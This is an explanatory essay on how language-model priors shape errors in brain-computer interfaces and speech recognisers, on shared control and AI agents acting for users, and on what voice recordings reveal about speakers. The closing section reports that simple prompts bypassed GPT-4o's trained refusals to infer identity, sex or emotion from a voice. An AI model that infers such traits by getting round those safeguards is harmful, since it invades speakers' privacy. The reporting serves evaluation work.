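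On the last day, when she read whole sentences, the decoder got 61.5% of characters right from the signal alone and 73.1% with a simple language model that predicted each character from the two before it. The language model removed about 30% of the errors but slowed output from 56.7 to 49.7 characters a minute. When she used her decoded speech to command a robotic arm, 78.3% of characters were right but only 54.0% of commands were, because a command counted as correct only if every character matched.

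How much the language model helped is uncertain, though. The test used five sentences, each read six times, and the 99% confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap (50.0 to 73.1% and 61.5 to 80.8%). Qian's team had also trained the language model on the sentences used in the experiment's tasks, which probably made it more helpful than it would be in free conversation. The woman could speak normally, and on the final day the software used the sound of her voice to find the start of each syllable. The study shows that surface electrodes can pick up a wide range of Mandarin syllables, but not yet how well they would work for a paralysed Mandarin speaker.

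Removing the language model shows what the signal contributes, but researchers also need to remove the signal and see what the rest of the system can do without it. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), researchers replaced brain recordings with random noise and had a system pick the matching sentence from a set. It ranked the right one first 66.3% of the time, because the length of each recording revealed the answer. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) addresses a related problem by decoding each word separately, so that the model cannot exploit the timing of the whole sentence. After this change, an explicit language-model prior helped much more. Such leaks mostly affect non-invasive research, where the signal is weak enough for a shortcut to outweigh it.

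### Two years of one man's conversation

The best evidence on errors in daily life comes from T15, the participant in the Davis trial. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,800 hours of use at home with no researcher present. In that time he produced 183,060 sentences (nearly two million words) at an average of 56 words a minute. His alternatives were a head-controlled mouse, at 6.3 words a minute, and an expert interpreter, at 6.8. He kept a full-time job throughout.

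After each sentence T15 looked at a button on the screen to rate it. Card and colleagues asked him to be strict, so that "cat" for "cats" counted as an error. By his ratings:

- 53.3% of sentences were completely correct at once.
- 12.9% were wrong at first, and he corrected them.
- 26.1% were mostly correct.
- The remaining 7.7% or so were incorrect.

In formal tests, where he copied sentences from a screen, the same system got more than 99% of words right. The two results differ partly because one counts words and the other counts whole sentences, and his sentences averaged nearly 11 words. If each word independently had a 99% chance of being right, about 90% of 11-word sentences would be perfect.

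The way T15 spoke explains more of the gap. The 99% figure comes from sessions in which he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. He found this tiring and gradually switched to mouthing words silently, which was faster. In copying tests, silent speech gave 96.5% accuracy at about 50 words a minute. At that accuracy, about 68% of 11-word sentences would be perfect. The 53.3% he reported implies a word accuracy of about 94%, and probably a little lower, since errors cluster. T15 told the researchers that the decoder sometimes goes off track and ruins a whole sentence.

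Several other things made conversation harder than copying. For most of the period he used an older decoder, and a bug interfered with its automatic recalibration until day 412 after surgery. He got tired, and he often ran several sentences together, making each utterance longer and so more likely to contain an error.

He also chose his own words. In the interview published in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), T15 says that sentences of three words or fewer come out worse because the decoder works better with more context. He thinks most of his completely wrong sentences come from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". Both remarks fit the formula, since a short sentence gives the prior little context, and an exact word is often a rare one, to which the prior assigns a low probability.

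Some of the sentences T15 allowed the researchers to publish show how hard the errors are to spot. He rated "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect. "Thank you and i will have this later" had one word wrong, and "He was also creating a video game for killer whales" was mostly correct. A visitor reading the screen would probably have thought the killer whale sentence was the least accurate of the three.

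From day 361, the software also gave the language model his recently decoded sentences, to help it choose wording that fitted the conversation. This should help somebody like the brewer, whose earlier remarks about beer would make "vat" more likely. But an uncorrected mistake can also influence later sentences, as happened with the decoded poems.

Outside the tests, T15's ratings are the only record of accuracy, because nobody else knows what he meant to say. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences, and he had reason to be careful because the decoder trained on the sentences he marked correct. He counted a sentence as "mostly correct" if about two-thirds of its words were right, so the 92% of sentences rated at least mostly correct include some with substantial errors, though he said that most of the longer ones were 85 to 95% right. Card and colleagues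 also note that he is one person with one disease, and that results may differ for others.

### Errors through the microphone

Speech recognisers also balance signal against expectation, but in many of them the language model is no longer a separate part. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, writes its transcript a piece at a time, predicting each piece from the audio and the text so far. *Automatic Speech Recognition* explains that such a network learns a language model implicitly from its training transcripts. Engineers can add a second language model and adjust its weight, but they can't simply switch off the built-in one. Whisper's developers, quoted in the chapter, report that early versions often inserted a plausible but almost always wrong name for the speaker, because many of the training transcripts included names.

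In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts they checked contained a more serious error, whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Their recordings included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and invented passages were more common when the speaker left long silences. Silent audio contains almost no evidence about words, so the text comes mostly from the network's predictions. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, which compares these errors with human hallucinations, 38% of the invented passages were harmful, and 19% involved violence or death.

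Koenecke's team tested software from 2023, but the later Whisper large-v3 still made some errors of this kind. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* used it to transcribe psychological tests. The researchers found the transcripts generally accurate but had to remove repeated phrases, as well as words the software had picked up from background chatter.

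Recognisers also make more errors for some groups than for others. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), an earlier study led by Koenecke, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap between the groups was just as large for identical phrases, so it came mainly from how the systems handled the sound, not from their expectations about which words were likely. But when a recogniser handles someone's pronunciation badly, it has weaker evidence from the sound and relies more on those expectations. That person is therefore likely to get more errors, and more of those errors are likely to be fluent.

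Later results show how much accuracy depends on the setting. *Decoding disparities* tested four recognisers on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients receiving care at home. The best, a general-purpose Amazon system, had a median word error rate of 39%, while Whisper's was 84%. The Amazon system's error rate averaged 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. Some of the errors arose because the software assigned correctly recognised words to the wrong speaker, which would not happen to a person dictating alone.

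Training on suitable recordings has improved speech recognition a great deal for people with speech disabilities. The Speech Accessibility Project, which collects speech from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and ALS, ran a competition in 2025 with more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people. The best entry had a word error rate of 8.11%, and 12 of the 22 valid entries beat Whisper large-v2. The entrants had tuned their systems to disabled speakers, so people who buy an ordinary smart speaker may not get the same benefit.

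Word error rates don't help much in evaluating the newest voice assistants, which answer directly from audio and may produce no transcript of their own. An evaluator has to judge from the answer whether the assistant misheard the user.

### Catching the errors

The simplest protection would be for the system to show how sure it is of each word, so that users check only the doubtful ones. This works only if the confidence figures are informative, and at present they often aren't. *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* found that the usual brain-to-text decoders stay highly confident even when they are wrong. The paper traces this to connectionist temporal classification, the training method that works without timing marks, which appears to rely on over-confident predictions to settle when each phoneme occurred. A different training procedure produced more reliable confidence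 without losing accuracy. It also helped the language model, because a less confident decoder gives it more alternatives to choose from.

Adding the prior can make the confidence figures even less reliable. In *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, Zhang and Liu (2026) used magnetic brain recordings of people listening to English. For each three-second stretch, a decoder had to choose the matching clip from 1,464 options. A prior based on the preceding stretches raised its accuracy from 44.4% to 58.8%. Zhang and Liu measured confidence as the gap between the two highest combined scores.

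They then looked at the cases that the decoder got wrong without the prior. When the right clip had initially ranked second or third, the prior fixed more errors at higher confidence. It fixed 42.4% of the least confident quarter of these cases and 84.4% of the most confident quarter. When the right clip had initially ranked between 21st and 50th, the prior rarely fixed the error, and it did so less often at higher confidence. It fixed 1.37% of the least confident quarter and 0.55% of the most confident.

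This happens because a right answer that starts far behind uses up most of the prior's boost catching up, so if it ends up first, its lead is small. The same boost can give a wrong answer that was already near the top a large lead over other wrong answers. In Zhang and Liu's illustration, the prior raises the right clip from 40th place to 7th but widens the gap between the top two wrong clips from 0.3 to 0.8, so the system becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The right clip had started below 20th place in 46.6% of the errors that remained after the prior was applied.

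Zhang and Liu address this by keeping the signal's score separate from the prior's and judging confidence from both. In their test, the decoder could either offer a short list of candidates or decline to answer. It answered 56.7% of the time with the combined score alone and 74.5% of the time with separate scores, and in both cases about 92% of its lists contained the right clip. The test used existing recordings of people listening, so it doesn't show how the method would work for someone trying to speak.

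A system that declines to answer makes more work for the user. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Davis group's first interface made T15 repeat the whole sentence if any word was wrong, which proved impractical. A refusal that left him with a blank screen would also make him repeat the sentence. Showing him the most likely alternatives would take him less effort.

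Peracha and colleagues redesigned the correction screen twice with T15's help. The first version offered whole alternative sentences, the second added alternatives for single words, and the third put everything on one screen and let him add, delete or type words:

| Version | Average time per correction | Sentences fully correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Second | 34 seconds | 41% |
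| Third | 62 seconds | 59% |

At his average speed, T15 could say about 58 words in 62 seconds. Spending that long on corrections may be worthwhile for a work report but not for a joke. Of the sentences he fully corrected, he fixed 91.2% by changing single words and 8.8% by picking an alternative sentence. The most successful method was typing the word on an on-screen keyboard, after which he marked 76% of sentences fully correct. Another language model supplies the suggested words, so they are least likely to include the word he wanted when it is unusual. T15 estimated that he could get a sentence completely right 30 to 40% of the time. This is lower than the rate in the logs for the third version, perhaps because he was thinking of all three versions.

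These figures suggest a better measure for speech BCIs than word error rate on prompted sentences. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, proposes judging a language model's help by how much it reduces total correction effort while preserving the distinctions the user meant to make. A language model that halves the number of errors but makes the remaining ones harder to find could do badly by this standard.

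Correction also depends on the right person seeing the text. T15 reads his words on a screen and knows what he meant. Someone talking to a smart speaker usually hears only the reply, and a dictated record may reach readers who never heard the speaker. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of a note in which "upper right canine" became "upper left canine", an error that a dentist planning an extraction from the note would have no reason to suspect. The researchers also tried grammar-correction software, which made the notes' grammar and layout almost perfect, and they worry that such polish makes clinicians trust a transcript too much.

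## When the AI finishes the sentence or carries out the action

T15's correction screen deals with words the software got wrong. Software can also add words that nobody attempted or take steps that nobody spelled out. In those cases, even a perfect transcript isn't enough to determine who produced the result. It helps to distinguish *authorship* (whose message it is), *agency* (who brought the action about) and *authorisation* (whether the person approved it).

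When a woman tells her sister "I'm furious about Sunday", the message, the act and the approval are all plainly hers. With an AI in between, they can come apart:

| Case | Authorship | Agency | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She tries to write "furious", the screen offers "upset", and she is too tired to refuse | The complaint is hers, the mildness isn't | Hers | Yes, reluctantly |
| A chatbot drafts a reply and she sends it with one click | The wording is the chatbot's, the view may be hers | Shared | Yes |
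| A helper program steers her cursor towards a button | No message, but the goal is hers | Shared | She agreed to have a helper, not to each nudge |
| She tells her husband "we need a new kettle" and an assistant orders one | The remark is hers, the order isn't | The assistant's | No |

In the kettle case, the recogniser may have got every word right. The tired user is harder to protect, because a log of her session would show that she deliberately chose "upset", and nobody reading it could tell whether she was happy with that choice.

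### Sharing control of a cursor and a robotic arm

In *shared control*, the user's decoded signal and an AI's prediction jointly determine the output. A speech decoder with a language-model prior is already an example. The AI's effect is easier to measure in movement tasks, where researchers can compare the same person with and without its help.

Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. An earlier version, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. The four participants wore an EEG cap. Three had no impairment, and the fourth was a man with a spinal cord injury who could not move his legs. He attempted to move his left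 leg, right leg or both legs, or stayed still, and the decoder turned these into the commands left, right, up and down. The team had tried two more people with paraplegia, but their signals did not yield the four commands, so the results apply only to people whose brain signals are usable.

In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. The copilot was a small neural network that the researchers trained on simulated users. It received the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, but not the target that the researchers had asked for, and it had to infer the target from the cursor's path. The software then mixed the two sources of movement:

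cursor velocity = 0.6 × (user's decoded velocity) + 0.3 × (copilot's velocity)

*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, gives the published gains from the copilot as 2.1 times as many targets per minute for the healthy participants and 3.9 times as many for the paralysed man. (The earlier version had 2.3 and 4.3.) Nearly all of the gain came at the end of the movement. The time to first touch the target did not change significantly, but the median time to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. So the participants mostly reached the targets themselves, with the copilot doing much of the stopping.

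Lee and colleagues report that the copilot inferred the right target on every successful trial, and add that otherwise the cursor would never have reached it. The result is therefore close to true by definition. It also implies that a user whose goal the copilot misjudges loses its help and has to fight a pull towards something else. The copilot could pull only towards the eight targets and the centre, so it could not help someone who wanted to leave the cursor in an empty part of the screen.

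The robotic arm gave the AI more to do. A camera located four coloured blocks and four coloured crosses, the participant steered the arm, and the arm grasped any block or released it over any cross that came within 2.54 centimetres. Without the copilot, participants had to hold the arm still over a block to pick it up. The supplement to the published paper lists how many single moves succeeded, meaning the right block on the right cross with no second chance:

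| | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Three healthy participants | 25 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

The 2026 review instead quotes a figure from a longer task, in which the paralysed man got 93% of the blocks to the correct place. In that task he moved four blocks in a set order, had no 40-second limit, and could put a wrong block back. Each round took him about six and a half minutes. Both figures are fair, but 10 out of 32 is the better guide to how often the arm did what he wanted the first time.

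The supplement also records cases where the arm's choice differed from the user's goal. In four of his seven rounds, the arm acted only on the block or cross that was close and best matched his direction of movement. In those rounds it once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached. In the other rounds, the arm acted on whatever was within range. That avoids wrong guesses about direction, but the arm will also grasp a block that the user is only passing over.

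Commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández said that such help improves the experience "without taking control away from the user". Lee and colleagues are more cautious, writing that shared control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. The experiment can't show which view is right, because the researchers chose every target. Users at home choose their own targets and may change their minds on the way to one.

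### Replies drafted by a chatbot

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, has ALS and cannot speak. In 2025 he invited questions on the social network X in a post that he said he was typing with his brain. Some of his answers sounded AI-written. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann reports that Smith told MIT Technology Review he had given his text to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked it for full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

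This is a sensible division. Smith claims the content and accepts responsibility for it, but doesn't claim the wording. His readers didn't know this, though, because one of the drafted replies told them that he was "typing this straight from my brain". In another case, the idea also came from an AI. A friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, and Smith picked a bouquet of carrots from its suggestions, calling it a "creative and funny idea". He chose the joke without having come up with it, as people do when they buy a card from a shop.

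Tangermann also points out that Musk controls the implant company, the chatbot and the platform. An owner in that position might try to steer what users say, and this concern about manipulation would arise even if Smith approved every word.

Smith was unlikely to remain the only one. Synchron has used OpenAI's models to build a chat feature for its implant users, among them a 64-year-old called Mark, according to a news report that Lifeboat reposted. Drafting is especially attractive for a device like Synchron's, which lets users choose and click but doesn't support fast speech. Picking one of four suggested replies conveys two bits. A 20-word reply contains roughly 100 bits, on Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter of English, so the model supplies nearly all of the information.

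The amount of information a user supplies isn't enough to determine authorship. A "yes" to a marriage proposal is one bit, yet it is clearly the speaker's own answer. But the person who says yes knows exactly what the question was, while a user who clicks on a 20-word draft may not have read it closely.

### Does a veto make someone the author?

According to one argument, the author of a message is whoever decides to send it as their own. A person who sees a draft, could stop it and lets it go out has made that decision, so anyone with a veto is the author, whoever or whatever supplied the words. This explains why a speech belongs to the politician and not the speechwriter, and it fits Smith's account. It also gives engineers a clear goal: show the user everything before it goes out.

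A veto's usefulness depends on how easily the person can use it. Reading a 20-word draft takes around five seconds, which is a long pause in a conversation. A decoder that produces sound as the user tries to speak leaves no time for review, so the user can only retract a word after it is spoken.

Refusing a draft also means writing something else. A 20-word reply takes T15 over three minutes with his head-controlled mouse and about 21 seconds with his speech BCI, while accepting the draft takes one click in both cases. If he accepted it when using the mouse, that would show only that he preferred it to spending over three minutes writing his own.

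A user may also send a draft that is only roughly right because other people are present. If a visitor is waiting or a carer is about to leave, rejecting the draft means another silence. The user has still authorised the message, in the sense that she could have refused it.

Being able to veto something easily doesn't make a person its author. A newspaper editor can stop any article without being the author of them all, and someone who blurts out an insult is its author even though they had no chance to stop it. A veto can establish authorisation, but only when refusing is a realistic option.

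One objection is that able-bodied people routinely accept suggested text, so paralysed people shouldn't be held to a higher standard. Email programs offer one-tap answers and phones finish words, and people rarely ask whether "Sounds good, thanks!" was really the sender's. This objection is strong, partly because if people get used to doubting the words of implant users, a doctor or relative who dislikes what a patient says can attribute it to the AI.

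The same standard should apply to everyone, but that doesn't make suggestions harmless. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) found that people who saw suggestions while captioning images wrote shorter captions, with fewer words that the software had not predicted. Those writers could have typed a different word in a second or two, and someone who needs ten times as long has more reason to accept the suggestion.

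A fairer test for any user is whether she stands by the text and could have said something else without much trouble. This hardly matters for a birthday message. For a will, a police statement or consent to an operation, the user should work without AI drafts and have as much time as she needs.

### From one sentence to a chain of actions

In October 2026 Neuralink showed an implant user giving a task to an AI agent. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes a participant with ALS, named Kenneth, who silently says "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. A Grok agent then takes over the computer, and in the demonstration it opened YouTube. Engineers had moved into his home for 72 hours and built eight new functions. Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* adds that he also phoned his wife in a synthesised voice. This was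 a company demonstration, and one successful task doesn't show how often the agent makes mistakes.

The silent phrase is a wake word, and it helps meet a demand that Silva and colleagues report from prospective users, that a device should respond only to deliberate attempts to speak. The bigger change comes after the wake word. As 凤凰网 explains, a person moving a cursor by thought may need dozens of small steps for one task and has to watch all of them. With an agent, she gives one sentence and the AI works out the steps, so each decoded word gets more done without extra electrodes.

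Someone who moves a cursor herself authorises each step by making it, while someone who uses an agent authorises only a goal. If she asks the agent to book a table for Friday, she has approved a booking, but perhaps not the restaurant it picks, the deposit or the marketing emails. This is true whether she asks by voice or through an implant, but a voice user can usually say "stop, not that one" at once, while an implant user who needs a few seconds to get the words out may be too late.

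### When the system should ask first

Asking for approval before every step would throw away the speed that makes an agent worth having. A simple rule weighs the two costs. Let p be the probability that the system has understood the request, H the harm if it carries out the wrong action, and C the cost of asking. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)H. Asking costs C whether or not there was a mistake. So the system should ask if

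(1 − p) × H > C

Suppose the system is 95% likely to have understood the user correctly (p = 0.95), and the burden of asking for confirmation is C = 1, measured on the same scale as harm. Switching on a lamp by mistake has a harm of 2, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. This is less than C, so the system should switch it on without asking. A mistaken payment has a harm of 100, so the expected loss is 5 and the system should ask. It should ask about the payment unless p is above 0.99, and about the lamp only if p is below 0.5.

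The probability p has to account for whether the user was addressing the system, whether it got the words right, and whether it understood what she wanted done. If each is 98% likely, p is 94%. For an implant, p can be much lower. At the 5.8% word error rate that Neuralink reported, a five-word request is decoded correctly about 74% of the time if errors are independent. The system still doesn't need to ask about the lamp, where the expected loss is 0.52 (0.26 × 2), but the expected loss for the payment rises to 26.

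The rule has three weaknesses. One is that the system has to estimate p itself, and decoders tend to be overconfident. If the software estimates p at 0.995 when it is actually 0.95, it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and makes the payment without asking.

The rule also assumes that asking catches the mistake. In 2018 an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a family's conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon said the device had mistaken a word for "Alexa" and then heard a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should get it, mistook part of the conversation for a name, asked whether the name was right, and mistook more of the conversation for "right". If asking catches only a fraction q of mistakes, the left side of the rule becomes q(1 − p)H. Here the confirmation step ran as designed, but q was close to zero because the confirmation relied on the same faulty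 speech recognition as the request. A tap on a phone would have been a separate check, as would a glance at a button, which is how T15 rates his sentences. The fraction also falls when a system asks so often that people say yes by reflex, which is a good reason not to ask before minor actions such as turning on a lamp.

The rule's last weakness is that it is unfair, because it would give the least protection to the people who find it hardest to object. For someone who answers only with great effort, C might be 6, and the rule would then let the payment through without asking. It is better to make the question easier to answer or the mistake easier to undo, for example by announcing the payment and holding it for ten minutes.

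Current assistants mostly decide whether to ask for confirmation based on the type of action. Siri normally reads a dictated message back and asks before sending it, though users can turn on automatic sending. Amazon lets Echo owners require a spoken code for purchases. In the shop and airline tasks of the τ-bench family, which includes the voice test by Ray and colleagues, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes an order or a booking. When OpenAI launched Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it said the agent should ask before placing an order or sending an email.

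These policies depend on H and largely ignore p. That is sensible for payments, because estimates of p are so unreliable. It works less well for actions with moderate H, and for actions with low H when the request is doubtful, where the rule would have the system ask. Moving an appointment to the wrong day might have a harm of 10, which at p = 0.95 is too little to justify a question. Saying "I've moved it to Tuesday" takes almost no time and lets the user catch the error if she is listening.

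### Who answers for mistakes

An AI system can't pay damages, so responsibility falls on some person or company. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system can get out of the resulting transaction if the system gave no opportunity, such as a confirmation step, to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. The rule suits a caller who says the wrong thing to a shop's voice agent, but it fits less well when the customer's own assistant mishears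 her and sends the shop a clear but mistaken order.

Responsibility can reasonably be divided using the three notions at the start. The user is responsible for what she approved when she had a real chance to check it, as Smith is. The company that supplies the decoder or the agent is responsible for actions she never approved, and for approvals it obtained through a question she could not practically answer. Shared control is the difficult case. If a robotic arm spills hot tea on a visitor, the cause may be the user's command, a decoding error or the copilot's pull, and the movement would look the same to an onlooker.

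To tell what the user intended from what the AI added, an investigator would need a record of the decoded signal, the AI's contribution and what the user accepted. Khajehnejad and colleagues list the provenance of decoded output (where each part came from) among the ethical problems of speech BCIs. A full record would also include the drafts the user rejected and the words they decided not to send.

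## What voice and brain recordings reveal beyond the message

A log detailed enough to show who wrote a message would also reveal a lot about the writer. When a man phones his pharmacy's voice agent to ask for a repeat prescription, the agent needs little besides his words. The recording also carries his accent, his rough age, his cold and his wife's voice from the next room. An *inference* is any conclusion drawn about him from the recording that he didn't state. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) sorts what audio models can leak into four groups: who the speaker is, sensitive attributes such as health, the people and places in the background, and information kept from earlier conversations or other users of the same device.

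### Why deleting the recording is not enough

Suppose the man later asks the company to delete his call. By then, four things may exist:

- the recording
- features computed from it, such as a voiceprint, which is a list of a few hundred numbers summarising how he sounds
- inferences, such as "male, about 70, possibly depressed", in his customer profile
- a trained model, if the company used the call to train one.

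Deleting the audio leaves the other three in place, because they no longer depend on the recording. The speech software company Phonexia makes *Age Estimation*, which can estimate a person's age from a stored voiceprint alone. The company suggests using it to filter calls or to choose advertisements by age group. A pharmacy that had deleted the call but kept the voiceprint could therefore still estimate the man's age, and might later learn more with better software. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon had kept transcripts of children's requests to Alexa after parents had asked it to delete them.

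Of the four, a trained model is the hardest to remove his data from. Training on the call slightly changes millions of numbers in the model, none of which is specific to him, so the only certain way to remove his data is to train the model again without it. Models tend to fit examples they were trained on better than new ones, so an outsider who has a clip of his voice can sometimes test whether it was in the training set. If the set came from a memory clinic, finding his voice there would reveal something about his health.

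### Who is speaking

Speaker recognition is the most mature of these techniques. Software turns two clips into voiceprints and measures how similar they are. Engineers often report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. ECAPA-TDNN, a recogniser that researchers at Ghent University published in 2020, reached 0.87% on clips of celebrities from online videos.

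Software that wrongly matches about 0.87% of other speakers is accurate enough to check whether a caller is the customer he says he is. Finding an unknown speaker in a crowd is much harder, because comparing one call with 10,000 stored voices at the same threshold will produce about 87 false matches. This matters for products such as Verus Voice AI, which LEO Technologies launched in July 2026 to identify speakers on prison calls (Stan, 2026, *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*). The review *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* notes that some authors liken the voice to a fingerprint and others dispute the comparison. A voice changes with age and illness much more than a fingerprint does.

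General-purpose audio models are much worse at telling people apart. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of 18 people. A user told the model a secret, then either the same person or somebody else asked for it. Gemini 3 Pro responded correctly 77% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. GPT-4o-Audio scored about 50% in both, which is what guessing would give.

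### Age, sex, accent and income

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio models on eight speaker traits, using 22,064 real clips, mostly from public lectures. The correct answers came from biographies and public records. The nine open models identified the speaker's sex correctly 93% of the time on average. Age and accent were harder, with best scores of 50% and 54%.

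VoxSafeBench used easier questions and mostly synthetic voices chosen to be distinct. Gemini 3 Pro picked the correct age group out of three 76% of the time and told native from non-native accents 90% of the time. Human listeners scored 95% on age and 98.5% on accent.

They also reused real HearSay clips to ask about five more sensitive traits. The table gives accuracy on the questions that each model answered:

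| Trait | Guessing | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Income | 33% | 46% | 45% |
| Weight | 25% | 42% | 42% |
| Health | 50% | 43% | 49% |
| Social class | 33% | 27% | 1% |

Neither model could infer health from a voice. Qwen identified social class correctly only 1% of the time, though random guessing would be right a third of the time. It must have kept giving an answer that was rarely correct, based more on its own assumptions than on the voice. An assumption can also happen to fit the sample, which would make a model look perceptive. HearSay tested for this by giving the models empty audio. On traits such as income, the weaker models answered much as they did when they heard a real voice, but the stronger ones changed their answers.

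The HearSay paper concludes that these models leak private attributes on a significant scale. Its evidence is convincing for sex and partly convincing for age and accent. For income and education, it shows only that models do somewhat better than chance on people who give public lectures.

### Signs of illness

Speech software built for one medical purpose can also pick up other information about a person's health. *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging* trained a model to estimate age from the speech of 2,928 people in five Latin American countries, then measured how much older each person sounded than they were. This gap was smallest in healthy people, larger in people with mild cognitive impairment, and largest in people with dementia. It also rose with blood levels of p-Tau217, a protein that is a marker of Alzheimer's disease. These are differences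 between groups whose ranges can overlap a great deal, so the gap for one caller may mean little.

*Developing and testing AI-based voice biomarker models to detect cognitive impairment* recorded 1,461 adults living at home in Japan in three-minute interviews with open questions, a format closer to ordinary conversation. The researchers trained their software on 979 of the participants and tested it on the other 482. They judged impairment by a memory screening test, not a doctor's diagnosis. They also considered age, sex and education as predictors, and age alone predicts a good deal about memory.

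In that sample, 36% of people had an impairment, which makes screening look more accurate than it would be where impairment is rarer. A hypothetical test that catches 80% of impaired people and wrongly flags 20% of the others would be right about 69% of the people it flagged in the Japanese sample. If a bank ran the same test on its callers without telling them, and perhaps 5% of them were impaired, it would be right about only 17% of those it flagged.

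Several conditions can also change a voice in similar ways. *Spontaneous speech enables scalable digital phenotyping of physical functional deficits in aging* looked for signs of physical decline in speech and had to rule out mood and memory as causes. Neither differed between its groups, but the researchers still recommend fuller psychological testing in future studies.

### Why emotion scores mislead

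When a program scores 80% at recognising emotion in speech, it has usually matched a label 80% of the time, and the label may be a poor guide to what the speaker felt.

Many of the high scores for recognizing emotion in speech come from recordings of actors. In the popular RAVDESS dataset, 24 professional actors speak two sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", in prescribed emotions. In 2021 Luna-Jiménez and colleagues reached 81.8% accuracy on its eight categories. A 2024 competition used podcasts, also with eight emotions, and the best of 31 teams had an average F1 score of about 36%. The difference between the two measures explains only a small part of the gap. Actors exaggerate to make the emotion clear, whereas the emotions on podcasts are mostly mild, such as slight amusement or annoyance, and often mixed.

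For natural speech, the emotion labels come from listeners, who often disagree. Researchers usually take the majority view or drop the unclear clips, and dropping them makes the test easier than real life. Listeners can also agree and be wrong. Parkinson's disease flattens the voice, so a cheerful man with Parkinson's may sound sad to everyone.

Culture is another source of error. Laukka and colleagues (2016) had actors from Australia, India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States express emotions, and asked listeners from the same countries to identify them. Listeners did better than chance with speakers from other countries, but best with speakers from their own. A model trained mostly on American voices may well be more accurate with American speakers than with others.

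General audio models seem to rely mainly on the words. VoxSafeBench tested them with angry-sounding voices asking, for example, how to use a freshly sharpened knife, and excluded clips in which the emotion was faint. Human annotators recognised the emotion in 91% of the clips they checked, but Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the anger in only 16% of its replies, and GPT-4o-Audio never did. Stress in daily life may be a better target than acted anger, and Topalian, Elbeji and colleagues (2026) look for vocal signs of it in *Voice Signatures of Momentary Psychological Stress in Real-Life Environments*. A weak inference can still do harm if a company acts on it, for instance by changing its sales pitch when a caller sounds lonely.

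### What assistants refuse to infer

OpenAI barred GPT-4o from inferring identity, sex or emotion from a voice and trained it to refuse, but *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) found that simple prompts bypassed the refusals. In HearSay, GPT-4o-Audio refused more than the other models. It declined every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 20% of those about health. Most of the open models refused almost no questions.

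In the HearSay study, instructing six models not to infer personal attributes raised refusals about income from 28% to nearly 100%, but refusals about sex stayed below 1%.

Companies publish little about how their newer voice models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's current voice models, reports that testers probed for speaker identification and the identification of sensitive traits. OpenAI writes that follow-up rounds confirmed its fixes, but it gives no scores for either risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists six kinds of harmful content that its safety policies aim to prevent, such as hate speech and dangerous advice, but the list does not include inferring traits from a voice.

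Gemini models may be refusing less often than they used to. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 46% of the income questions in HearSay, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 3% of those in VoxSafeBench. The two tests worded their instructions differently, which may account for part of the drop.

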